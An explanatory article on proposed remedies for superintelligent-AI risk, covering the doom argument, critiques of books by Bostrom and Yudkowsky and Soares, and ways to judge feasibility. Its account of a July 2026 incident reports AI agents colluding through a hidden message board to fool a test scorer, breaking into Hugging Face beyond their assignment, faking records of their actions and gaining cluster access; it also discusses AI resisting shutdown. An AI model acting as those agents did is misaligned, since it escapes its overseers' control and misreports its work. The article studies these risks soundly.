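# Proposed remedies for the risks of superintelligent AI, and whether they are feasible

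## What is the danger, and what would count as a remedy?

Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. As of December 2026, no developer has announced such a system, but several companies say they are trying to build one. Some researchers and some of these companies warn that people could lose control of it, with results as bad as human extinction. A remedy is any deliberate measure to lower that risk, whether technical, legal, diplomatic or educational. Critics often complain that those who give these warnings offer no practical measures. Testing that complaint requires a clear idea of the danger, because a measure that works against one version of it may do nothing against another.

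Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how capable an AI must be to qualify. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call for prohibition with more than 71,000 signatures, uses a similar standard. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Sanders and Casar announced in the US Congress in September 2026, sets a much lower threshold, which an AI would meet by matching human performance across a broad range of tasks.

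Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. According to the report, loss of control requires a system that can undermine control, tends to do so, and has been deployed where it has the chance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people passively hand over control without any resistance from the AI.

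Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. Some definitions, such as the one in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), go further and require the system to be consistent with human values and interests. A system whose makers had bad aims could meet the first definition but not the second.

### The argument for danger

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A longer version has five steps and is close to the one that *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) draws from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

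1. Developers will sooner or later build superintelligence. They have strong profit motives, and no known law of physics stands in the way. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same, could bring it on quickly. (Disputed.)
2. Developers will not understand what they have built. They do not write a model line by line. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until its outputs score well, and nobody can read off from the weights how the model will behave in new circumstances. (Few people dispute this.)
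3. The system will end up pursuing aims that its makers did not intend. (Disputed.)
4. Such a system will resist correction, since correction would keep it from its aims, and a superintelligent one will win. (Disputed.)
5. Nobody gets a second try. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems meet their first real test on a system that can already defeat its makers. (Disputed.)

Small experiments show how unintended aims can arise. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin always lay in the same spot during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers any better.

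Some sceptics doubt that AI will become superintelligent. One expert surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Others question whether intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising, or expect developers to run out of human-written data. Cappelen and colleagues reply that millions of merely human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous enough. Recent progress has also weakened the sceptics' objection. In December 2025, Kraus called the Riemann hypothesis arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics, and a proof found with AI appeared eleven months later.

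The objections to the later steps have held up better. Kraus points out that engineers, unlike natural selection, can halt training, run tests and make changes, and may get useful help with alignment from AI systems too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. On the fourth step, Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that a hostile system would face monitoring by other models, tighter laboratory security and billions of people and AI agents with reasons to stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how far the standard arguments about AI systems resisting shutdown support predictions of catastrophe. The "no second try" step depends on a sharp jump from systems that are safe to study to systems that can overpower everyone, which no one has shown will happen.

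Another complaint, made by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, is that attention to extinction may keep society from dealing with the harm AI does now. Critics also distrust the companies giving the warnings. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators describe the two companies as seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. That is a reason to examine the remedies the companies prefer, but it has no bearing on whether the five steps are true.

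### Where AI stands, and the July 2026 incident

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a computer with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. They judged that agents could not yet work autonomously for long periods. As of December, the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did up to late 2025.

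In July 2026 agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a string of characters, the "flag", as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was an internal-only research model running under reduced safeguards. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible.

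Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flags without doing the tasks. In their written reasoning, however, they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore began working together to fool the scorer, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest.

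The attack grew out of that effort. Agents looked to Hugging Face for records that might reveal how the scorer worked, and METR found that this mattered more to them than stealing answers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Agents noted in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their assignment. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, all of them small tests. The agents' stated reason for tampering was to deceive the scorer, not people. The whole campaign was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

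METR's account is limited because OpenAI chose the period under study and could redact non-public information, the investigators relied on AI to read most of the transcripts, and the investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. That gap matters because OpenAI missed several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before the company began stopping the runs on July 19.

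Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three degrees: "deviation", which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and total, as in extinction. On the published facts, the July incident was a deviation. But Stix and colleagues also quote a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that defines loss of control more broadly, to include any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, and the July incident meets that definition.

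The incident supports the third step of the larger argument most strongly, because training had produced agents that cooperated to pursue a high score by means their makers had ruled out. It supports the fourth step much less, since the agents sought only a passing grade and people stopped them. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and so do supporters of much stronger measures. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, cited the attack when announcing the bill with Casar, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

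### Misuse and conflict between states

Misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm and the system obeys, is a separate danger. Conflict between states is another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They treat this risk separately from the help that capable AI would give to hackers and makers of biological weapons.

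A remedy for one of these dangers can leave the others untouched or make them worse. Training a model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses guards against misuse, but it would not have stopped the agents in July. Perfect alignment with the makers' aims would solve the July problem but make a malicious maker more dangerous. A country that halts development alone lowers the risk that its own companies will lose control of an AI system, but, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out, it risks falling behind its rivals. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely catastrophe, would recognize a right, as a last resort, to strike facilities that are building it. MIRI's *Summary* presents the treaty as a way to avert war, but an opponent could reasonably fear that it would lead to one.

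A few measures help against all of these dangers. For example, strong security around a model's weights makes it harder for criminals or rival states to steal the model, and for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

### Four kinds of remedy

Remedies against loss of control differ in what they act on.

| Acts on | Examples | How it would lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of development | Slowdown, pause, ban, international limits on training | Dangerous systems arrive later, or never |
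| The conduct of developers | Company policies, safety laws, outside audits | Developers test, guard and monitor what they build |
| Knowledge of how to make AI safe | Funding for alignment research | Better methods are ready in time |
| Public pressure on governments | Education, campaigns, petitions | Governments become more willing to adopt the other three |

A slowdown means developing AI more slowly, a pause means stopping until stated conditions are met, and a ban means prohibiting development with no planned end. Proposals do not always use the words this way. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition" that would end once there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which is a pause under these definitions.

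Cappelen and colleagues arrive at a similar division by asking how humanity might survive. Either a scientific barrier stops progress, or a ban does, or powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the harmful ones. They treat these as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. The chance of disaster is then the chance that all four fail:

P(disaster) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

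where each f is the chance that a layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every f were one half, the result would be about 6 percent. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show why the layers' independence matters. Suppose that the same commercial race that defeats a ban also leaves too little time for safety work, so that the last two layers fail 80 percent of the time. The result rises to 16 percent. A remedy that looks weak alone can therefore be worth having if it fails for different reasons than the others do.

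### FLOP and compute thresholds

A rule about dangerous models has to specify which models it covers, preferably before anyone has built them. Most proposals use the size of the training run, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, or of chips, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). MIRI would monitor training above 10²² and prohibit it above 10²⁴. As of 2025, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set outright limits, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

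Training size is a convenient stand-in for capability. Models trained with more computing have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts but can test a model's abilities only once it is finished. Large runs are also hard to hide. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run, Barnett notes, and a handful of factories make nearly all such chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, 16 of them, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, would need about 20 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, while 10,000 would need 12 days.

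Training compute is becoming a worse stand-in for ability, though. According to estimates that Barnett collects, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how this extra computing, together with further training by trial and reward, has become more important relative to the initial training run that early rules measured. In an example from *Beyond Training*, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ with enough computing at run time. Neither the European nor the American threshold counts run-time computing. The researcher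 Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Barnett answers that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and restrict some research into more efficient training. Heavy run-time computing might also need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. But he concedes that counting FLOP would no longer help if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

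## Do the warnings really come without practical proposals?

People who complain that warnings about superintelligence lead to nothing practical may mean any of four things:

1. The author describes a danger and proposes nothing.
2. The author proposes something too vague to act on.
3. The proposal is concrete but could never happen.
4. The proposal is concrete but would do more harm than the danger.

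Reviewers of three well-known books have complained that the books offer no proposals, or that their proposals are vague, impossible or harmful. Readers can check the first two complaints by reading the books. The other two are harder to settle, but a critic who makes either one concedes that the book contains a concrete proposal. The same critic can't consistently dismiss a book both for offering nothing and for demanding a police state.

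### Barrat and Bostrom

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published *Our Final Invention* in 2013 after interviewing researchers about machines that might outthink people. Seth Baum, who researches global catastrophes, reviewed the book that year in Scientific American under the same title. He called it "unfortunately quite weak" on solutions and counted about half a chapter on what anyone could do.

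Baum took the warning seriously. He knew Barrat, advised MIRI without pay, and thought a major AI disaster much more likely than a major asteroid strike. He also suggested remedies: research into safe designs, and measures to stop people from building dangerous ones, perhaps starting with a ban on high-frequency trading. Allison Berke, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, saw a different gap in Barrat's and Bostrom's books. Berke thought Barrat and Bostrom could have learned from nuclear weapons and space travel, which had also prompted predictions of catastrophe that people averted partly through cooperation and safeguards.

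The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed remedies at much greater length in *Superintelligence* (2014), so reviewers complained instead that they were vague. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, called the book by far the best work on the subject, but found "little in the way of concrete suggestions" in its final chapters. For example, Bostrom proposed that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Brundage found this hard to disagree with but difficult to apply, because Bostrom gave little idea of which technologies he meant or how anyone would change the pace of their development. Bostrom also wanted rival AI projects to collaborate, but didn't explain how to get competing companies to invest in one another. Brundage judged that none of the technical methods of control was detailed enough to implement soon.

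Dan Gordon was ruder, joking in *Machine Smart* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that Bostrom's plan amounted to lifetime employment for philosophers. He still took the argument seriously, and his review helps explain why the plan was vague. Nobody in 2014 knew how to get from existing software to general intelligence, so nobody could say how to control the result. Current proposals can specify chips and training runs because current systems depend on them.

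In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that Bostrom had overlooked simple remedies. Davis wanted every machine to have an off switch it could not reach, and ordinary, well-understood programs to run power grids and nuclear weapons. To make an AI behave ethically, he would choose a group of admirable dead people and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He argued that an AI clever enough to manipulate people would have to understand human morality, and he saw no great technical difficulty in getting it to obey what it understood.

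The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence against that last step, because the agents noted that the attack was outside their assignment and continued anyway. The off switch worked better, but people used it only weeks after the first warning signs. An off switch also does little good once a system has copied itself to machines its makers do not control.

Davis also said he would not object to rules that halted AI research "far short of human intelligence", modeled on the limits that biologists set for gene-splicing experiments after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. He added that such rules need not affect any research in the foreseeable future. As a sceptic, he conceded little by saying this in 2014, but today such rules would be close to the most radical proposal on offer.

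### What Yudkowsky and Soares ask for

That proposal comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's founder and its president, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The blogger Scott Alexander lists their demands in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), and other reviewers supply further details:

- The leading countries sign a treaty to stop further progress in AI.
- An international authority monitors any cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024.
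- Governments outlaw the publication of research into more powerful or more efficient AI techniques.
- The treaty's members act against any country that builds AI in defiance of it, if necessary by bombing its data centers, even if that country threatens nuclear retaliation.
- The halt lasts for decades, while people look for a safe way forward. The authors tentatively suggest enhancing human intelligence and putting the enhanced people to work on alignment.

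They ask much less of people in the near term. They want political leaders to say they are open to a treaty, so that no country has to fear falling behind by stopping alone. They ask everyone else to spread the word, protest and vote.

The chip rule would require owners of clusters above the limit to accept monitoring, but it would not ban people from owning good computers. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares note that nine such chips would cost at least $270,000. They chose a low limit because they think one that is too low would hamper a few interesting projects, while one that is too high would get everyone killed. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 16. The research ban would keep more efficient algorithms from undermining the chip limit.

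*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, also on the website, explains how governments could do it. The few firms that make advanced AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for one of the key machines. Governments could therefore stop the supply of new chips by watching a few companies. Existing systems such as ChatGPT could keep running on chips that inspectors monitor. Like Davis, the authors cite Asilomar as a precedent, but they doubt that a voluntary halt would survive the money now at stake. They call their proposals "first-draft ideas" and invite experts to improve on them.

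### Could it happen?

The demands are specific enough that most critics attack them as impossible or harmful. Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, reports in *More Was Possible* (2025) that mainstream AI safety organisations see the demands as "policies that can't be implemented and would tank the global economy".

Alexander does not doubt that major countries could enforce a halt once they had agreed to it, since they have run arms control regimes before, but he questions how they would come to agree. Planning chip inspections before they do reminds him of socialists debating which jobs they will have in the commune after the revolution. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asks readers in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* to suppose that the desire to stop is already widespread and powerful. MIRI's researchers concede in *An International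 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the political will does not yet exist.

Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), doubts that the world will give up the wealth expected from AI unless it sees proof that superintelligence is possible, close and uncontrollable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that countries would have much less reason to cheat if most of the world understood that building superintelligence is suicide, because their leaders do not want to die either. This is plausible, but the treaty would then depend on convincing governments of an argument that many specialists reject.

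### Would it do more harm than the danger?

Neil Chilson, in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), calls the plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". Chilson argues that AI is already improving health and productivity, and that a complete research ban backed by militarized international bodies would put the world on a "permanent wartime footing". James Ball, in *The end is nigh* (2025), thinks the threat of military strikes could itself set off a nuclear war.

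Yudkowsky and Soares say that their measures "won't make much of a difference in most people's daily lives". This is more plausible for what people already have than for what they would miss. Patients could keep using today's chatbots but would not get any medicines that more capable systems might have discovered over the following decades. Investors in AI and chip companies would immediately lose a lot of money.

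Whether a halt is worth the sacrifice depends on how likely extinction is without one. Suppose a halt would cut that chance in half. Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the chance at about 95 to 99 percent. A halt would then remove nearly 50 percentage points of risk, which would justify almost any sacrifice. Alexander's own estimate is below 25 percent. At 20 percent, a halt would remove 10 points, which is still an enormous benefit. For someone who puts the chance at one in a million, a halt would remove almost no risk, and Chilson's objection would be decisive.

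Chilson does think the danger is slight, partly because language models only predict text and partly because, in Chilson's view, programmers build the goal-setting parts of AI agents by hand, using methods that people can inspect. The claim about programmers is hard to maintain after the July incident, in which agents pursued an aim that no programmer had given them. Chilson also argues that markets, institutions and other complex systems would constrain even a very intelligent machine. That argument does not depend on the claim about programmers, and the incident does not undermine it.

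### Does a missing remedy refute a warning?

A warning can be true even if nobody knows a remedy. An astronomer who finds an asteroid on course for Earth is right about its path whether or not anyone can deflect it. Likewise, superintelligence could be dangerous even if every proposal in these books were useless.

Alexander suspects that people often reason the other way: the warning would change everything if it were true, it is not obviously true, and changing everything would be inconvenient, so it must be false. He admits to doing this himself with predictions that falling sperm counts will soon make natural conception impossible. He also sees some merit in the habit. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilization of millions of people, and the predicted disaster never came. But the same habit led commentators to play down COVID while it was still confined to China. Because discounting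 inconvenient warnings has a mixed record, finding out whether the warning about superintelligent AI is true still requires examining the argument for it.

A remedy can, however, show what its author believes about the danger. Collier argues that strict chip monitoring follows from the assumption that one AI will rapidly outstrip all others and that no other system will be able to watch or counter it. Readers who find the remedy extreme have a reason to examine that assumption, which she says the book barely defends.

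The complaint also matters to anyone deciding whether to raise the alarm, because some warnings have backfired. According to Transformer's *Book Review* (2025), Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major backer, and one of OpenAI's founders was an avid reader of his work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Altman was needling an opponent, and nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without Yudkowsky, but the episode shows that people can hear that AI will be immensely powerful and ignore the warning not to build it. Chilson adds that talk of extinction makes the public more willing to hand power to governments and big companies, and could encourage terrorism. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers in a footnote that violence would not work.

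A warning can also lead people to look for remedies that its author did not have. Brundage mentions that Elon Musk, who had recommended Bostrom's book, gave $10 million for research on keeping advanced AI safe. Bostrom had not solved the technical problem, but he had helped convince people it was worth working on.

### Must an adequate remedy be drastic?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the more practical measures that critics ask for will not work. According to Alexander, MIRI regards modest measures, such as more open companies and better regulation, as about as useful as a hard hat against an asteroid. Piper gives another version of the argument. If a plane has a 50 percent chance of crashing, the airline grounds it before calling in the engineers.

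*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* also rejects a compromise in which governments would prepare now for a halt and decide later whether to carry it out. It says the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late.

They are right that being easy does not make a remedy adequate. But their argument for a drastic one depends on their account of the danger, above all the disputed claim that nobody gets a second try. Piper points out that waiting for more evidence is fatal only if a company might build superintelligence by accident overnight, and she considers that premise the weakest part of their case. Collier says that most researchers in the field expect more gradual progress. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a sudden leap, but she replies that without one it is hard to see why every milder measure must fail. Kraus argues that milder measures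 could be valuable, especially if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

The comparison with a plane also leaves out what would be lost. An airline that grounds a plane for tests loses a few flights, whereas a worldwide halt would last for decades. Even readers who accept the whole account of the danger may doubt the remedy. The reviewer for Transformer finds it understandable that people with the authors' beliefs would demand such measures, but says the authors spend too little time explaining why policymakers should choose them, or what is wrong with the alternatives.

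### Proposals and complaints in 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of powerful AI. Jeremy Kahn (2026), *Fortune*'s AI editor, had heard most of the warnings before. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, he called the essay a must-read, "but more for his remedies than his warnings". Amodei wants rich people to give more away, and Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth. He also wants companies to find new work for employees whose jobs AI disrupts, and governments to redistribute wealth through progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular.

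These proposals are concrete, but they address unemployment and inequality and would not help anyone correct or shut down a superintelligent system. Amodei also calls for export controls on advanced chips and legal limits on AI surveillance, mainly to prevent AI-enabled tyranny. As a safeguard against loss of control, Kahn notes, Amodei repeatedly cites the "constitution" that Anthropic has written for its model Claude, which also sets Claude apart from rival products. Kahn considers Amodei sincere but says the essay is also a marketing message, and Quartz similarly describes it as a positioning statement.

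By September, a group that issues warnings was making the same complaint about governments. Kraus had suggested in 2025 that visible harm from AI might push politicians to act, while Yudkowsky and Soares had said that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". The July attack was a shock of roughly this kind. When the UN General Assembly opened two months later, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

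Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for action but said that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". He listed four for every country to adopt immediately:

- licensing that forces companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are safe and controllable;
- legal liability for AI companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
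- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement;
- exclusion from the market of companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

This is more definite than a call for pacing, though parts of it are still open to Brundage's old criticism of Bostrom. No developer understands its models well enough to honestly give the guarantee that Aguirre wants, so his licensing rule would work as a pause on the most capable systems unless loose enforcement reduced it to paperwork. The statement would halt recursive self-improvement but does not define where it begins. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote almost all of one of its products, and a regulator would have to decide at what point such help counts as AI building better AI. Exclusion from the market is easier to implement, because a government can do it without a treaty. But it works only on companies that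 need that country's customers, and it does not stop them from training a dangerous system elsewhere.

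## How can anyone judge whether a remedy is feasible and would work?

A remedy is feasible to the extent that people who tried to put it in place and keep it there would succeed, and effective to the extent that it would lower the risk once in place. A remedy can have one quality without the other. The leading AI companies could all publish a pledge to be careful tomorrow, but it might change nothing. A worldwide halt might remove most of the danger while it lasted, but governments may never agree to one.

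Feasibility and effectiveness often trade off, because politicians weaken measures to pass them. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) reviewed ten American environmental proposals from the 1970s. Every bill that passed made concessions to the people who stood to lose from it, such as later deadlines, compensation and research grants for affected states. The bills that failed had, on average, made less effort to accommodate those people. Such concessions improve a bill's chances but can reduce its benefits by more than they save the losers.

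### Impossible or only unlikely?

*Political Feasibility*, by the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), roughly defines a state of affairs as feasible if people could bring it about. It then refines this definition into two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in *Feasibility Four Ways*. The first is a yes-or-no test, which a proposal fails only if it breaks a hard limit, such as a law of logic or physics. The second measures how probable success is if someone tries. Soft limits, such as a hostile public or an unsuitable economy, lower that probability without reducing it to zero.

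Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes both tests as probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

Feasible at all: P(outcome | action) > 0, for at least one action open to someone

Degree of feasibility: P(outcome | best action open to anyone)

She thinks the yes-or-no test rarely helps in politics, because almost every serious proposal passes it. Degrees of feasibility are more useful because people can weigh them against the value of the outcome. A goal with a low chance of success may be worth pursuing if the result would be very good, but a goal with no chance never is. Critics who say that a treaty to halt AI "could never happen" usually mean that it is unlikely. Alexander, for instance, doubts that governments will agree to a halt but accepts that they could enforce one.

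Feasibility differs from likelihood because it is judged "given that someone tries". Lawford-Smith's example is emigration from North Korea. Kim Jong-un could easily let people leave, so allowing emigration is highly feasible for him, although he probably won't do it. Taking in North Korean immigrants is much less feasible for Australia, because it depends on him. Unwillingness counts as an obstacle for an agent only when it is someone else's. By this standard, a US president cannot call an AI treaty infeasible merely because the White House does not want one, but Chinese reluctance would be an obstacle. For a campaigner with no influence over either government, the reluctance of both would be an obstacle.

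Southwood's *The feasibility issue* describes a difficulty for definitions of this kind. Suppose the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to attempt a rescue. He would succeed if he tried, so the definition counts the rescue as feasible, which strikes many people as wrong. Groups raise another problem, because even if every member could do its part, they might not all be able to work together. For example, each government might be able to sign a treaty, but none will sign before the others.

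Southwood also distinguishes feasibility from cost, since something can be ruinously expensive and still feasible. Critics who call MIRI's demands both impossible and economically ruinous are therefore making two separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### Technical, political and administrative feasibility

A remedy can fail for technical, political or administrative reasons. It is technically feasible if someone knows how to do what it requires, such as detecting a hidden training run. It is politically feasible if enough people with the power to adopt it will do so. It is administratively feasible if an agency would have the staff, money and legal authority to carry it out. *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) lists similar categories among the indicators that UN climate report authors use to assess ways of cutting emissions.

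A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), at least 91 percent of experts considered each of 27 safety measures technically feasible. But the survey assumed that the law would require the measures and that competent regulators would oversee them, so it did not test most of what makes a measure politically and administratively feasible. Specialists in European AI policy questioned for *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) broadly agreed that enforcement would matter more than a law's technical details.

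A remedy also has to last. One US president was able to issue an executive order requiring reports on large training runs, but the order did not last. Lawford-Smith argues that a claim about feasibility should specify a period, since people rarely want an outcome for only a day. Durability matters most for a halt meant to last decades. If the chance of repeal were 10 percent in every four-year presidential term, a halt would have a 35 percent chance of surviving for 40 years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

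### A formula for comparing remedies

Zeckhauser proposed ranking policies by their net benefit multiplied by their chance of adoption. He added that this chance could itself be a product: the chance that a bill passes, times the chance that officials implement it, times the chance that it survives in court. For remedies against superintelligence, a similar formula is:

expected reduction in risk = chance of adoption × chance of compliance × reduction if complied with

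The chance of compliance is the chance that developers and governments obey the rule if it exists. The climate researchers Nielsen, Stern and Dietz use a comparable scheme in *Improving Climate Change Mitigation Analysis*. They distinguish how much a change could achieve if everyone made it, whether an initiative to promote it can get started, and how much people would change their behavior in response.

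The following example is invented, and none of its figures is an estimate of a real proposal.

| | Chance of adoption | Chance of compliance | Reduction if complied with | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Disclosure law for AI companies | 75% | 80% | 4% | 2.4% |

The ban has a 5 percent chance of being both adopted and obeyed, in which case it would halve the risk. The disclosure law has a 60 percent chance but would cut the risk by only 4 percent. These reductions are shares of the existing risk, so if the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent, the ban would lower it on average to 9.75 percent.

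The two remedies score almost equally, and small changes in the estimates reverse their order. The disclosure law would come out ahead if the ban's combined chance were 4.7 percent instead of 5. It would also be clearly ahead if it cut the risk by 5 percent instead of 4, which would raise its expected reduction to 3 percent. Nobody can estimate the chance of a treaty precisely enough to tell 5 percent from 4.7 percent. The formula therefore can't settle a comparison this close, but it can show that one remedy is ten times better than another, or that an argument depends on a particular number.

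Multiplying probabilities can also make success look less likely than it is. In the 1970s the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky used such a calculation to explain why government programs fail. If a program needs twenty approvals, each 90 percent likely, the calculation gives it only a 12 percent chance of getting them all. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the model's probabilities and concluded that its result depended on its assumptions. The model assumed that approvals are independent, but winning over one powerful official may bring several others along. Supporters who lose a vote can also try again. A ban with a 5 percent chance of passing each year would have a 40 percent chance of passing within ten years, if the attempts were independent. The US Congress passed a law on strip mining in 1977, on the fourth attempt.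 According to Zeckhauser, the industry had by then accepted it as inevitable.

A decision-maker should also separate the chance that governments try to adopt a remedy from the chance that they succeed if they try. Suppose the ban's 10 percent chance of adoption combines a 20 percent chance that the major governments seriously try with a 50 percent chance that they succeed if they do. An outsider betting on adoption needs the 10 percent, but the governments need the 50 percent when deciding whether to try, because the 20 percent only reflects uncertainty about a choice that is up to them.

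The formula omits side effects. A ban would delay new medicines and could drive development into secret laboratories with worse safeguards. The formula also doesn't account for a rule that only the more careful companies obey, which might leave development to the reckless ones and raise the risk.

Remedies also affect one another. Suppose that a disclosure law, by revealing alarming incidents, would raise the ban's combined chance from 5 to 8 percent. That would add about 0.9 percentage points (0.6 × 0.03 × 0.5) to the disclosure law's expected reduction, bringing it to 3.3 percent, well ahead of the ban. But if the disclosure law made politicians feel they had done enough, and the ban's chance fell to 3 percent, the disclosure law's expected reduction would drop to 1.8 percent. Hamlin points out that actions can be feasible separately but not together. For example, two bills may compete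 for the same few weeks of a legislature's time.

### Where the estimates come from

A theory of change sets out, step by step, how a measure would produce its result and what has to be true at each step. A disclosure law, for example, works only if a company notices an incident and reports it, and if an official then understands the report and has the power to act. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had early warning signs and was slow to act on them, which suggests a weak step in this chain. The method is best at finding such weak steps, but a chain with no obvious weak step shows only that success is possible. Jewell and Cherp warn that adding detail to a story about the future can make people more confident in it, even though each added condition is another way for it to fail.

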